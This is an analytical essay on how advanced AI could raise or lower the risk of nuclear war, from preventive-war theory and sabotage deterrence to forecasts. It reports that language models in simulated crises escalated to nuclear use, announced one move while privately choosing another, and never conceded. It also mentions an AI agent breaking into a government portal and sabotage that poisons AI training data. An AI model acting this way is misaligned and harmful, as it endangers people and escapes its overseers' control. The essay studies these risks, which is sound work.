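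Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how big a shift in power must be to cause a war. Suppose two states are competing for influence over a region worth 100 points. Each has an even chance of winning a war today, and a war would destroy 10 points, so the declining state can expect 45 points (half of 90) if it fights now. If it waits a year, its rival's chance of winning rises to 80%. The rival could then expect 72 points from a war (80% of 90), so the declining state would have to concede 72 to avoid one, and would keep 28. Both states would prefer a permanent equal split, worth 50 each, to a war now. But nothing would stop the rising state from demanding 72 next year, so the declining state attacks now, because 45 is better than 28.

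The rising state could offer the whole region for the first year, but a patient rival would care more about all the years after that. For patient states, war is the better choice for the declining side when

*D* × (1 − *d*) > *d*

where *D* is the increase in the rising state's chance of winning and *d* is the share of the prize that war destroys. In the example, 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, which is more than 0.1.

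The speed of the shift matters as much as its size, because *D* is the change between one round of bargaining and the next. If the same 30-point increase took ten years, the left-hand side would be only 0.027 each year, and the two states could adjust their bargain gradually.

The formula also implies that a war that destroys over half of the prize is never worth starting, because *D* cannot be more than 1. This is reassuring about nuclear war, but it assumes that a later war would be just as ruinous for the rising state. The third row below goes beyond Powell's example by dropping that assumption.

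| What the declining state expects | Points if it fights now | Points if it waits |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's chance of winning rises from 50% to 80%, and any war destroys 10% | 45 | 28 |
| The same shift, but any war destroys 60% | 20 | 68 |
| Rival will later be certain to win without damage, but a war now destroys 60% | 20 | 0 |

A nuclear war can look rational to a government that expects to lose its ability to retaliate, so much of the argument about AI and war is about whether AI could defeat a second strike.

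Some historical evidence supports the theory. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who claimed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. In 1914, German leaders were willing to risk a general war because they feared the growth of Russia's army. But they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, so Fearon thinks the preventive motive was only one cause of the war.

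The nuclear age is more encouraging. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons for four years and did not attack the Soviet Union to keep it. The United States also seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, as *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) points out, but never did. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, but neither country had nuclear weapons to respond with. No government has yet started a war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from becoming stronger.

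### A promise not to use AI for conquest

AI could shift power much faster than railways or steelworks did. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that if AI took over AI research and made it only ten times as fast, a decade of progress would take a year. A small lead could then become very large before a rival could catch up. The worst fear is that one state would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning it could get its way on everything that matters and keep that position indefinitely.

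Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask whether the United States could convince other governments that it would not use such an advantage to threaten their survival. They see two main reasons why even a sincere promise might not be believable. The gains from breaking it might far exceed any penalty, especially since a dominant state would have little to fear from the countries it had betrayed. The government's aims might also change, either because new leaders took office or because having so much power tempted the existing ones.

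The risk of war would not be much lower just because private companies lead American AI development. Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, the Go-playing system built by Google's London-based subsidiary DeepMind, as a sign of American state power.

Patell and Guest suggest partial remedies, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern how AI systems behave. They do not think these would fully reassure a government that was certain the United States would win and had bad intentions. But few governments would be that certain, because a rival might doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, or that it would use one to destroy other states.

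These doubts greatly weaken the case for war. Suppose a Chinese leader gives each of the three claims an even chance, assuming the ones before it are true. The chance of China being crushed is then one in eight. If the leader otherwise expects to keep 50 points, waiting is worth about 44, compared with 20 for a war that destroys 60% of the prize. The leader would have to be more than 60% sure of being crushed before war looked better, or more than 90% sure if war would destroy 90%. Even these thresholds are too low, because they assume that war would stop American AI.

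The calculation shows how certain a government would have to be before a preventive nuclear war made sense, although real leaders do not make decisions with a points table, and some might risk almost anything to avoid foreign domination. Sabotage requires much less certainty because the losses would be much smaller.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In their view, a state would not try to gain a monopoly on superintelligence because it would expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeded.

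The rivals could start by spying on the project. Next they might corrupt its training data or make its chips fail more often, and the developers could mistake this sabotage for ordinary bugs. If that failed, they could openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply with cyberweapons. The last steps would be missile strikes on data centres and then wider hostilities, though Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles would probably be unnecessary.

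"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that states are already in a standoff it calls mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which each can sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate through AI. Large AI projects are hard to protect. Nobody can reliably defend a data centre above ground against hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long, could push the cost of the project to several hundred billion dollars, and would not stop sabotage by a disloyal employee. The resulting stalemate might delay superintelligence. To make the stalemate safer, the paper recommends that governments agree in advance on what each step of escalation means, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections.

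*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that this kind of deterrence depends on each side being able to monitor and sabotage the other's AI projects. Monitoring is harder than sabotage, because everyone would recognise a nuclear attack, but deciding whether an AI project has become dangerous takes judgement. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR could only roughly estimate how much the company's progress had sped up. A foreign intelligence service would normally have less access, so it might miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one.

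Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, raise another problem. If developers learned to protect their projects against hacking and other sabotage, deterrence would rest entirely on the threat of missiles, which they consider dangerously unstable. Better security at AI companies is desirable for many reasons, but it could make war more likely in this way.

Karl Mueller of RAND describes the opposite difficulty in the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He writes that some attacks on AI projects are so cheap that a state may try them even with little chance of success, and so hard to trace that the victim cannot credibly threaten to retaliate. If so, low-level sabotage will happen whether or not anyone adopts MAIM as a policy.

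The closest precedent for covertly sabotaging a rival's AI project is Stuxnet, a computer worm generally attributed to the United States and Israel that damaged Iranian centrifuges from about 2009. It neither started a war nor stopped Iran from enriching uranium. AI projects may be harder to stop this way, because developers can keep copies of their models and start again. Covert sabotage therefore seems likely to delay a rival by months without causing a war. The danger of war would rise if sabotage stopped working and a government had to choose between firing missiles and letting its rival pull ahead.

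A missile strike on a data centre would not necessarily lead to nuclear war, just as the fighting between India and Pakistan in 2025 did not. But neither country was trying to destroy something the other considered vital to its future, whereas a state attacking a leading AI project would be.

### Whether AI could defeat a second strike

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that superintelligent AI could use better sensors to find a rival's nuclear weapons and billions of tiny drones to disable them. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, take this possibility seriously but are not convinced. Fearon, in an essay for the same collection as Mueller's, is much more sceptical. How plausible it is depends on the kind of weapon and defence.

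Submarines are the hardest nuclear forces to destroy because an attacker would have to find and sink all of them at almost the same time. Suppose the United States had eight missile submarines at sea, and AI gave an attacker an independent 95% chance of sinking each one. The chance of sinking all eight would be only 66%, and a single survivor could carry about 90 warheads. Goldstein and Salib also note that physics limits how well engine noise travels through churning seawater. Fearon mentions a colleague's suggestion that the nuclear powers could hide submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Qinghai Lake if the oceans no longer concealed them.

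**Mobile missiles** are probably more vulnerable. In 1991 American and allied aircraft hunted Iraq's mobile Scud launchers for weeks, and a later US Air Force survey could not confirm that they had destroyed any. Satellites and drones are far better now, and AI can search their images much faster than people can. But the defender can build more decoys, or make the launchers' movements unpredictable by moving them at random. Fearon cites the analyst Edward Geist, who argues that combining the data from all the necessary sensors may be beyond any computer. That seems too strong, because results of this kind usually concern exact solutions to the hardest cases, and an attacker might manage with good approximations.

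**Missile defence** would have to stop hypersonic missiles that change course in flight and large numbers of decoys. A determined enemy could also avoid it altogether, for example by smuggling in a small bomb the way traffickers smuggle drugs. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can cross an ocean, partly because it worries about American missile defences.

A **cyberattack** could not reach the weapons directly because they are not connected to a network, but Goldstein and Salib think it might affect the systems that transmit launch orders. Fearon expects governments to isolate those systems more thoroughly if the threat grows. Disabling them would also be temporary, so an attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before communications returned.

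Fearon considers a disarming first strike and a perfect defence separately, but an attacker could combine imperfect versions of both. If a first strike destroyed 90% of China's 620 warheads and missile defence stopped 90% of the rest, about six would get through. Six warheads could kill millions of people, which ought to deter any American president, but a Chinese leader might not want to rely on that. China has more reason to worry than Russia because its arsenal is much smaller.

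An attacker could not rehearse such an operation either. AI could simulate it, but the simulation would depend on guesses about hidden forces, and the attacker could lose several cities if one guess were wrong. AI therefore seems unlikely to soon make any government confident enough to launch a disarming strike.

That conclusion is less certain for superintelligence. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that humans trying to work out whether it could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas trying to work out how humans might defeat them. But even a brilliant weapon design takes time to become useful, because it needs factories, trained crews and exercises. Fearon's point about these delays is strong for the first year or two, when a rival would still have time to respond, but much weaker over several decades.

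A government that thought AI threatened its nuclear forces might respond in ways that would make an unintended nuclear war more likely, even if AI could never have disarmed it. Goldstein and Salib describe three such responses. The government could let more officers order a launch, in case an assassin killed the president. It could build a "dead hand" that fires automatically unless someone keeps cancelling the order. It could also threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile and cause a nuclear winter.

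Forecasters are undecided about deterrence but do not expect a world war. When forecasters on will_aldred's question gave a 30% chance that deterrence would no longer hold five years after AGI, those on a related Metaculus question gave only an 8% chance that a third world war would have happened by then. Unless different people answered the two questions, most of those who expected deterrence to fail must have expected it to fail without a world war in that period.

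In another Metaculus forecast, users expected the first nuclear attack around November 2035, if one happens by 2100. With a constant risk of 1.2% a year, the median date would be about 2055, so the forecasters thought the danger was concentrated in the next decade. However, only 23 people had answered, and they may have been thinking more about Ukraine than AI.

Even if deterrence holds, AI could cause more conventional and proxy wars. Goldstein and Salib expect a country with a large lead in AI to win most of these wars, and so to start more of them. It would avoid invading nuclear-armed states, but it might fight over places its rivals valued too little to risk nuclear war. These wars would do great harm but would not threaten industrial civilisation unless one side misjudged how much the other valued the place in dispute.

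### The case for getting to AGI quickly

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, believes that a long, uncertain approach to AGI is more dangerous than AGI itself. Governments can count missiles, but they cannot easily tell how good a rival's AI is, because the important progress is in private code and data, so they may assume the worst. Kreps compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were unsure about each other's forces and had repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She argues that ending the uncertainty sooner would leave less time for a disastrous mistake. AGI could then help leaders avoid crises by predicting how a rival would react to a blockade or to sanctions.

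Kreps's argument depends on the race being open enough for governments to follow one another's progress, for example through published test results and information about computing power. She admits that a country could put itself at a disadvantage if it was open and its rival was not. Competition between companies already discourages openness, as Anthropic's redactions of METR's evidence showed.

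She also assumed in 2025 that AGI was 15 to 30 years away. If it arrives by about 2030, the uncertain period will be short whatever governments do, so they would gain less by shortening it.

Better information does not solve the commitment problem, which can cause a war even when neither side is uncertain about anything. Sometimes better information makes war more likely. Powell gives the example of Britain in 1939, when Hitler's occupation of the rest of Czechoslovakia made British leaders more certain about what he wanted, and therefore more certain that they would rather fight than let him have it. Clear proof that the United States was about to gain a decisive lead could have a similar effect on Chinese leaders. Openness reduces tension if it shows that the two countries are about equal.

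Under the formula for preventive war, speed also makes war more likely, because a sudden shift in power is harder to bargain over than a gradual one. Miles Brundage, writing in the same collection, expected AI to outperform people at almost all valuable computer work by the end of 2027, and thinks that pace alone makes crises likely. He warns that a government might feel compelled to strike first if it thought a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear forces. Kreps is probably right that secrecy is dangerous, but probably wrong that moving faster would solve the problem.

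### Whether leaders would notice, or care

All these arguments assume that leaders would recognise a decisive lead in time to act, which Rendall and colleagues doubt. Superintelligence does not exist yet, and politicians with no experience of it may dismiss it as science fiction. The United States and China also seem unlikely to attack a nuclear-armed country over what looks like an ordinary technology business. Rendall and colleagues think this could change if one side's AI were visibly improving itself rapidly, and they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba.

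Chinese leaders might also have good reasons to let American companies develop AGI first. Mueller suggests that they might prefer to copy American discoveries and use them better, in which case bombing the laboratories would be self-defeating. They may also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. Rendall and colleagues see no sign yet that China is racing towards superintelligence. President Trump has said that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but that does not show he believes losing would mean national destruction.

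The risk of war also depends on how quickly AI advances. Before attacking, a government would have to notice its rival's lead, decide that it was decisive and prepare for war, which would probably take months. If AI went from automating research to superintelligence in a few weeks, rivals would have no time to launch a preventive war. If it took twenty years, they could catch up or find ways to protect themselves. The most dangerous pace is probably in between, where one country pulls ahead over a year or two in view of its rivals. Lifland's median estimate of two years from automated coding to superintelligence falls within that range.

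A war over AI would most likely begin as a crisis about something else. Rendall and colleagues worry about Taiwan, which China claims. A blockade would slow American AI companies more than Chinese ones, so it would have some of the same effect as a missile strike on American data centres, with much less risk of immediate nuclear retaliation. But American companies would keep the chips they already had, so a blockade would make sense as a preventive measure only if Chinese leaders thought superintelligence was still years away. Fear of American AI could help cause such a war without being enough to start it alone, as fear of Russia did in 1914, if it made Chinese leaders willing to take a risk over Taiwan that they had so far refused to take.

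## What AI systems do in simulated crises and in military command

In a crisis over Taiwan or anything else, some of each government's advisers would probably use AI. This could make nuclear war more likely even if nobody wanted to fight over AI and no government let a machine launch a weapon. Researchers have studied part of this danger by having language models play the leaders of nuclear-armed states.

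### Language models as national leaders

In July 2023 Bloomberg reported that the US Department of Defense was testing five language models on military planning in a simulated conflict. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites those tests as a reason to study how such models behave, and reports that several models tended to escalate simple conflicts. Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to the summary in Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario strongly affected the models' choices.

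Most of these early studies asked for one decision or used very simple rules. Payne, who works at King's College London, built a longer game for three models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, which makes 21 games, with 329 turns in all. The players led two fictional nuclear superpowers loosely based on the Cold War. One had better technology but weaker conventional forces, and the other had stronger conventional forces and a leader who liked taking risks. A turn worked as follows:

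1. Each model assessed the situation and how far it could believe its opponent.
2. It predicted the opponent's next move.
3. It announced what it intended to do and privately chose what it would actually do. The two did not have to match.
4. Both sides moved at once. Occasionally the program replaced a move with a more aggressive one, and only the side that had made the move knew this was an accident.

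The models chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They saw only descriptions, but the program gave each action a score, up to 1,000. In 95% of the games at least one side reached 450, the score for using tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. In 76% at least one side reached 850, the score for threatening strategic strikes. The figures for each model are:

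| Model | Reached 450 (tactical use) | Reached 850 (strategic threat) | Reached 1,000 (all-out war) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The first column may overstate how often the models used nuclear weapons. A strategic threat scores higher than tactical use, so a model that made the threat without using any nuclear weapons would apparently still count as having reached tactical use. In one game Claude preferred the threat because it meant "staying below actual nuclear use".

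The last column covers only three cases, and only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. GPT-5.2 chose an expanded campaign of nuclear strikes in one game and a final nuclear warning in another, and the accident rule turned both into all-out war. A critic on the forum LessWrong objects in *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* that accidents could only make a move more aggressive and happened only after a game had reached nuclear threats. Real accidents can also weaken an attack, for example when a missile fails or an order does not arrive.

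GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when the scenario set a deadline. In open-ended games it reached the level of tactical use only 17% of the time and lost every match against another model. In games with a deadline, it reached that level every time and won 75% of them. Payne accepts that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, which may explain part of the change.

None of the models ever made a concession, although eight of the 30 available actions were concessions or forms of surrender. The mildest action they chose was to return to the starting position, which they did in about 7% of moves. After a nuclear threat or attack, the other side reduced its own aggression only 25% of the time.

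### What these games can and cannot predict

A game like this shows how a particular model tends to behave under a particular set of instructions. Payne's instructions encouraged boldness, since some scenarios presented a model with an opportunity that might not come again, and every game ended with a winner. People also readily launch nuclear missiles in computer games, but this doesn't show what they would do as president. Lamparth's study deals with this problem better because it compares models with human experts, but those models are now very old.

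The results do not predict what a government would do. A real leader can consult allies, telephone the enemy or wait until morning, and would expect to live with the consequences. Payne notes that nobody is proposing to let language models make nuclear decisions. The games also do not test whether an AI seeking power would avoid nuclear war to protect its own data centres, since the models had nothing to lose.

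The exact percentages are unreliable because there were only 21 games, and all three companies have since released newer models. But the change in GPT-5.2's behaviour is still useful evidence. A ministry that tested the model only in open-ended scenarios might have concluded that it was a cautious adviser, then received very different advice in a crisis with a deadline. Anyone who plans to use a model in a crisis should therefore test it under time pressure first.

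### How AI could cause a war without launching anything

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* dismisses the idea that AI will start a nuclear war any time soon. Slovic and Lin (2026) also place the danger in human decisions, but think present AI systems could make those decisions much worse. Their article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, says that AI could give leaders false information or too much information, speed up a crisis, and worsen mistakes that people make anyway.

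One such mistake is psychic numbing, in which people's feelings fail to keep up with the number of victims. Slovic and Lin describe an experiment in which nearly 3,000 American adults read about a ground war with Iran that the United States could win. They could choose to continue the war or to end it sooner, with no further American troop deaths, by destroying a city with a nuclear weapon. Among people told the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6% preferred it, compared with 27.6% of those told it would kill 2 million. When the researchers then showed people both strikes side by side, support for the larger one fell to 5.1%, but support for one strike or the other rose to 40%.

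The participants had accurate casualty figures, so more accurate AI would not have corrected their judgement. The second part of the experiment also suggests that whoever draws up the list of options strongly influences the choice. If officials let an AI draft that list, its tendencies could affect the decision even though a human makes it. However, the public's survey answers are a poor guide to how presidents would act, and American presidents refused to use nuclear weapons in Korea and Vietnam.

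False information has already caused at least one close call. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, Lillis and Cohen (2026) wrote for CNN that in the spring, during the war with Iran, a report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a language model to produce the report, according to Biddle's *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (2026). American forces prepared to intercept the ship, but officials discovered that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo and called off the operation (The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*, 2026). CNN relied on four anonymous sources, one of whom said that the report "almost started a war".

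That is probably an exaggeration. In 1993 the United States wrongly believed that the Chinese ship *Yinhe* was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The US Navy followed it for weeks, and an inspection in Saudi Arabia found nothing. China was furious, but there was no fighting. Human analysts made that mistake without AI. AI changes how many such reports an intelligence service can produce, and how convincing a wrong one looks.

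The number of incidents matters even if each one is unlikely to lead to war. Suppose AI errors caused one additional serious incident between nuclear powers every year, and one in a thousand of these led to a nuclear attack. These incidents would add 0.1 percentage points to the annual risk of a nuclear attack, about a twelfth of the 1.2% from Laplace's rule. Nobody knows the real numbers, and better checking could keep them much lower.

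Accurate information can also mislead. In one of Slovic and Lin's examples, an AI correctly detects that mobile missile launchers are moving, and a worried official sees this as possible preparation for an attack. An analyst who knew the same launchers moved every month might have ignored the movement. An AI that reports every movement gives officials many more chances to misread one and less time to ask about each.

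### Overtrust and speed

People who work with a reliable machine tend to stop checking it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. *Artificial intelligence and the future of strategic stability* suggests that the risk is greatest when a technology is new and people believe it works better than it does. Overconfidence in a system for detecting missile launches could be disastrous.

Suppose an AI warning system never misses an attack and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. If the chance of an attack in peacetime is one in a thousand a year, only about 3% of alarms would be real. In a severe crisis, an officer might put the chance of an attack that day at 1%, and on that estimate the same alarm would be 99% likely to be real.

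The officer's conclusion depends on the false-alarm rate, which nobody can measure for a crisis that has never happened. Developers would have to train the system mostly on simulated attacks, and real forces on high alert might behave in ways the simulations left out. If the false-alarm rate in a crisis were one day in a hundred, only about half of the alarms would be real. An officer who trusted the developer's figure would be 99% certain when the evidence justified only 50%. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov doubted a new warning system, but an officer who had used an excellent AI every day for ten years might find it harder to doubt the system.

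Keeping a human in charge therefore gives less protection than it seems to. Rivera and colleagues warn that officials may come to carry out an AI's proposals with so little thought that the AI is in effect making the decisions. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* similarly argues that much depends on whether the people using the system can still exercise judgement. Someone with three minutes, one recommendation and no independent information can exercise very little judgement.

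Braulio Fausto, a Mexican diplomat quoted in *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (Karim, 2026), fears that the speed of AI systems will leave leaders less time to deliberate and calm a crisis. But AI does not make missiles fly faster. A missile from Russia takes about half an hour to reach the United States, and one from a nearby submarine may take less than 15 minutes. AI shortens the time for a decision only if one side acts sooner, either because AI lets it or because it expects its rival to act sooner.

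Cyberattacks could cause this kind of haste. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports a warning from a group of American and Chinese experts that an AI system might interfere with a nuclear command network, leaving Washington or Beijing only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked. Military command networks are much better protected than the Australian Medicare portal that OpenAI's agent broke into. But OpenAI took 54 days to record that breach, so a government could not count on learning in time that an intrusion was an AI company's mistake.

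AI in conventional weapons could also raise the risk of nuclear war. Rethink Priorities' *Examining pathways through which narrow AI systems might increase the likelihood of nuclear war* describes two ways this could happen. An incident involving autonomous weapons could escalate, or such weapons could shift the balance of conventional forces so far that the weaker side relied more on its nuclear arsenal. Conventional weakness has led to such reliance before, when NATO planned to use nuclear weapons early in a European war partly because it expected to lose a conventional one.

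### What armed forces use now

There is little public evidence about AI in nuclear command. The United States has said since 2022 that a human will remain involved in every step critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. But in September 2025, *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* (Hirsh, 2025) quoted Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists as saying that the Pentagon seemed to have no standing guidance on whether or how to use AI in nuclear command and communications. Futurism reports that a senior official answered such worries by affirming human control over nuclear weapons. These statements are compatible, because requiring a human to decide does not settle which software may prepare the information.

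AI is better established in work that comes before a decision. The false report about the Chinese ship shows that at least one American analyst was using a language model for intelligence during a war. Futurism also quotes an account of senior commanders who want help applying all the results of a war game in a real crisis. If those results came from language models playing one another, a commander could mistake the habits Payne found in them for evidence.

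Rules that apply only to nuclear weapons would not cover much of this. Experts told Hirsh that decisions about nuclear targets and escalation are becoming harder to separate from decisions about conventional ones. For example, an AI used for conventional planning might recommend bombing a radar station that the enemy relies on to warn of nuclear attack, and bombing it would affect the nuclear balance too.

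Some nuclear automation is much older than language models. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system for sending launch orders if an attack destroyed the country's leadership. Officers in a bunker apparently still had to take part. Perimeter shows that a government may automate part of its nuclear forces if it is afraid enough of losing the ability to retaliate.

Armed forces adopt most technology slowly, which gives governments some time. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) argues that the pace of adoption matters more for nuclear risk than the pace of AI research, because a military has to fit a new tool into its training and routines before the tool helps much. This argument is convincing for warning satellites and command networks, which take years to replace, but less convincing for chatbots, which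 an analyst can start using right away.

### What the United States and China have agreed

In November 2024 President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's written account of their meeting. The political statement did not define control or provide a way to check it, but it was the first time the two leaders had said this together.

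Two summits in 2026 dealt with AI more broadly. Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that AI was on the agenda for Xi's visit to the White House in September. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the United States had announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents.

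After President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). No written statement released after the talks included this agreement (Voice of America, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, 2026). China's account said only that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (quoted in Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). Neither side has explained how the agreement will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

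Bessent's version covers far more decisions than the 2024 statement but requires only human involvement, not control. A person who approves a list of a hundred targets in a minute is involved in the decision but hardly controls it. His wording would also be hard to apply to missile defences, which may have to fire before anyone can approve each shot.

Governments have readily rejected the idea of letting an AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, but Perry World House notes that they have not formally committed to ruling it out. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the principle of human control into working safeguards. For example, a government could require two different kinds of sensor to confirm an attack before an alarm reaches its leader, or have officers record their own judgement before they see the AI's.

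Neither country could easily check whether the other was following such rules. Inspectors can count missile silos, but a computer looks the same whether or not it is running an AI that recommends targets. But Perry World House thinks AI might offer more room for agreement than other nuclear questions, partly because much military AI has commercial origins, so some of the standards for testing it are already public. Shared tests could help both countries avoid bad systems, even if neither could prove which systems the other was using.

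The incident channel may be more useful than the declaration, because it could help when something has already gone wrong. If an AI agent from an American company broke into a Chinese military network, American officials could tell Beijing before it drew its own conclusions. But the channel would work only if the other side answered, and in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

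### How AI could make war less likely

AI could also prevent some of the mistakes that have nearly caused wars. A system that compared satellite warnings with radar, weather and the position of the sun might have recognised within seconds that sunlight had caused Petrov's false alarm. Fausto accepts that AI could identify threats more accurately and give officials a better picture of events. If AI analysed a warning in one minute instead of five, a leader would have four more minutes to think, unless the government used them to act sooner.

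Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, sees benefits from using AI for less dramatic work, such as planning operations and predicting when equipment will need maintenance. Better-maintained sensors should break down less often and so cause fewer false alarms. These uses also leave people time to find a mistake before it does harm.

Payne suggests running thousands of war games between models to look for weaknesses in alliances and deterrence, a scale that would be impossible with human players. He adds that researchers would first have to establish where models reason as people do. A model that never makes concessions would be a bad guide to how the Cuban missile crisis might have ended, since both Kennedy and Khrushchev made them.

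Verification may be the largest opportunity. Russia and the United States stopped exchanging official figures for their strategic weapons in 2023, after Russia suspended its participation in New START. AI can search satellite images for new silos, submarines and launchers much faster than human analysts, so governments might be able to check some future limits without inspectors on the ground. However, a World Economic Forum article (2018) warned that the same surveillance could convince a country that its rival could find and destroy its nuclear weapons. Counting silos with AI would reveal little new to an attacker, because they are already easy to see. Tracking mobile launchers in real time would also help verify a treaty, but it would give an attacker their positions.

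## Combining the estimates: which is likely to come first

A first calculation can treat war and AI as unrelated, although AI could make war more or less likely and a war could delay AI. Using the median expert forecast of nuclear war, this calculation gives a 0.7% to 7% chance that a nuclear catastrophe happens before very capable AI arrives. The chance rises above 20% if war is more likely than the median forecast and AI takes decades. Most of these wars would probably not cause civilisation to collapse, so the chance that collapse comes first is lower.

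### The basic calculation

Suppose that nuclear catastrophe has a constant rate of *w* per year and that advanced AI has a constant rate of *a*. The chance that war comes first is war's share of the combined rate:

*w*/(*w* + *a*)

Statisticians use this formula for competing risks, to find how likely each of several events is to happen first. If war has a rate of 1% a year and AI a rate of 9%, war comes first one time in ten.

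AI forecasters usually publish a median date, which has to be turned into a rate. At a constant rate, the chance that AI has still not arrived after *t* years is e^(−*at*). If the median wait is *m* years, that chance is one half when *t* = *m*, so

*a* = ln 2/*m*, or about 0.693/*m*

A median wait of five years gives a rate of 13.9% a year. (The chance of arrival within the first year is slightly lower, 12.9%, because *a* is a continuous rate. For rates as low as those of nuclear war the difference is negligible.)

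For war, the nuclear experts' median forecast of 5% over 20 years gives *w* = 0.256% a year. The middle half of their forecasts ranged from about 0.05% to 1% a year.

For AI, a two-year wait is roughly what Lifland and colleagues expect, with some allowance for optimism. A five-year wait fits a date around 2030 or soon after. It is also not far from Metaculus's median for AGI, which was February 2033 in early September 2026, according to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog. A twenty-year wait matches a superforecaster panel's median date of 2047 for AGI, assuming it arrives this century.

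The chance that nuclear catastrophe comes before advanced AI is then:

| Annual rate of nuclear catastrophe | AI wait of 2 years | AI wait of 5 years | AI wait of 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| 0.256% | 0.7% | 1.8% | 6.9% |
| 1% | 2.8% | 6.7% | 22% |

The middle figure, for example, is 0.256/(0.256 + 13.9), or 1.8%. Doubling the wait for AI has almost the same effect as doubling the rate of war, so the same percentage error in either matters about equally.

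The formula estimates which event would come first if there were no deadline. With a deadline, neither event may happen in time. If *w* is 0.256% and the wait is five years, there is a 91% chance that AI comes first by the end of 2045, a 1.7% chance that war does, and a 7% chance that neither happens by then. With a twenty-year wait, the chances are 47% for AI, 3.5% for war and 49% for neither.

### How much weight to give slow AI

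Few people are sure which wait is right. Someone who considers all three equally likely would average the results in the middle row and get 3.1%, compared with 1.8% for the middle wait alone. The twenty-year wait accounts for nearly three-quarters of that average, so the answer depends more on the chance that AI takes decades to arrive than on whether it arrives in 2028 or 2031.

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when a majority of panellists would agree that AGI exists. To count as AGI, a commercially available system had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority would agree before 2100. Assuming they did, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it would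 happen by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

A constant rate fits these answers poorly. With a twenty-year median, it would put a quarter of the probability in the first eight years, whereas the experts put it in the first twelve or thirteen. A better method is to divide the experts' forecast into four equally likely periods, take a date near the middle of each, and work out the chance of a nuclear catastrophe before that date. The calculation also has to include the 20% of cases without AGI this century. At the median expert rate for war, the chance that nuclear catastrophe happens this century before any AGI is about 9%. At 1% a year, it is a little under 30%.

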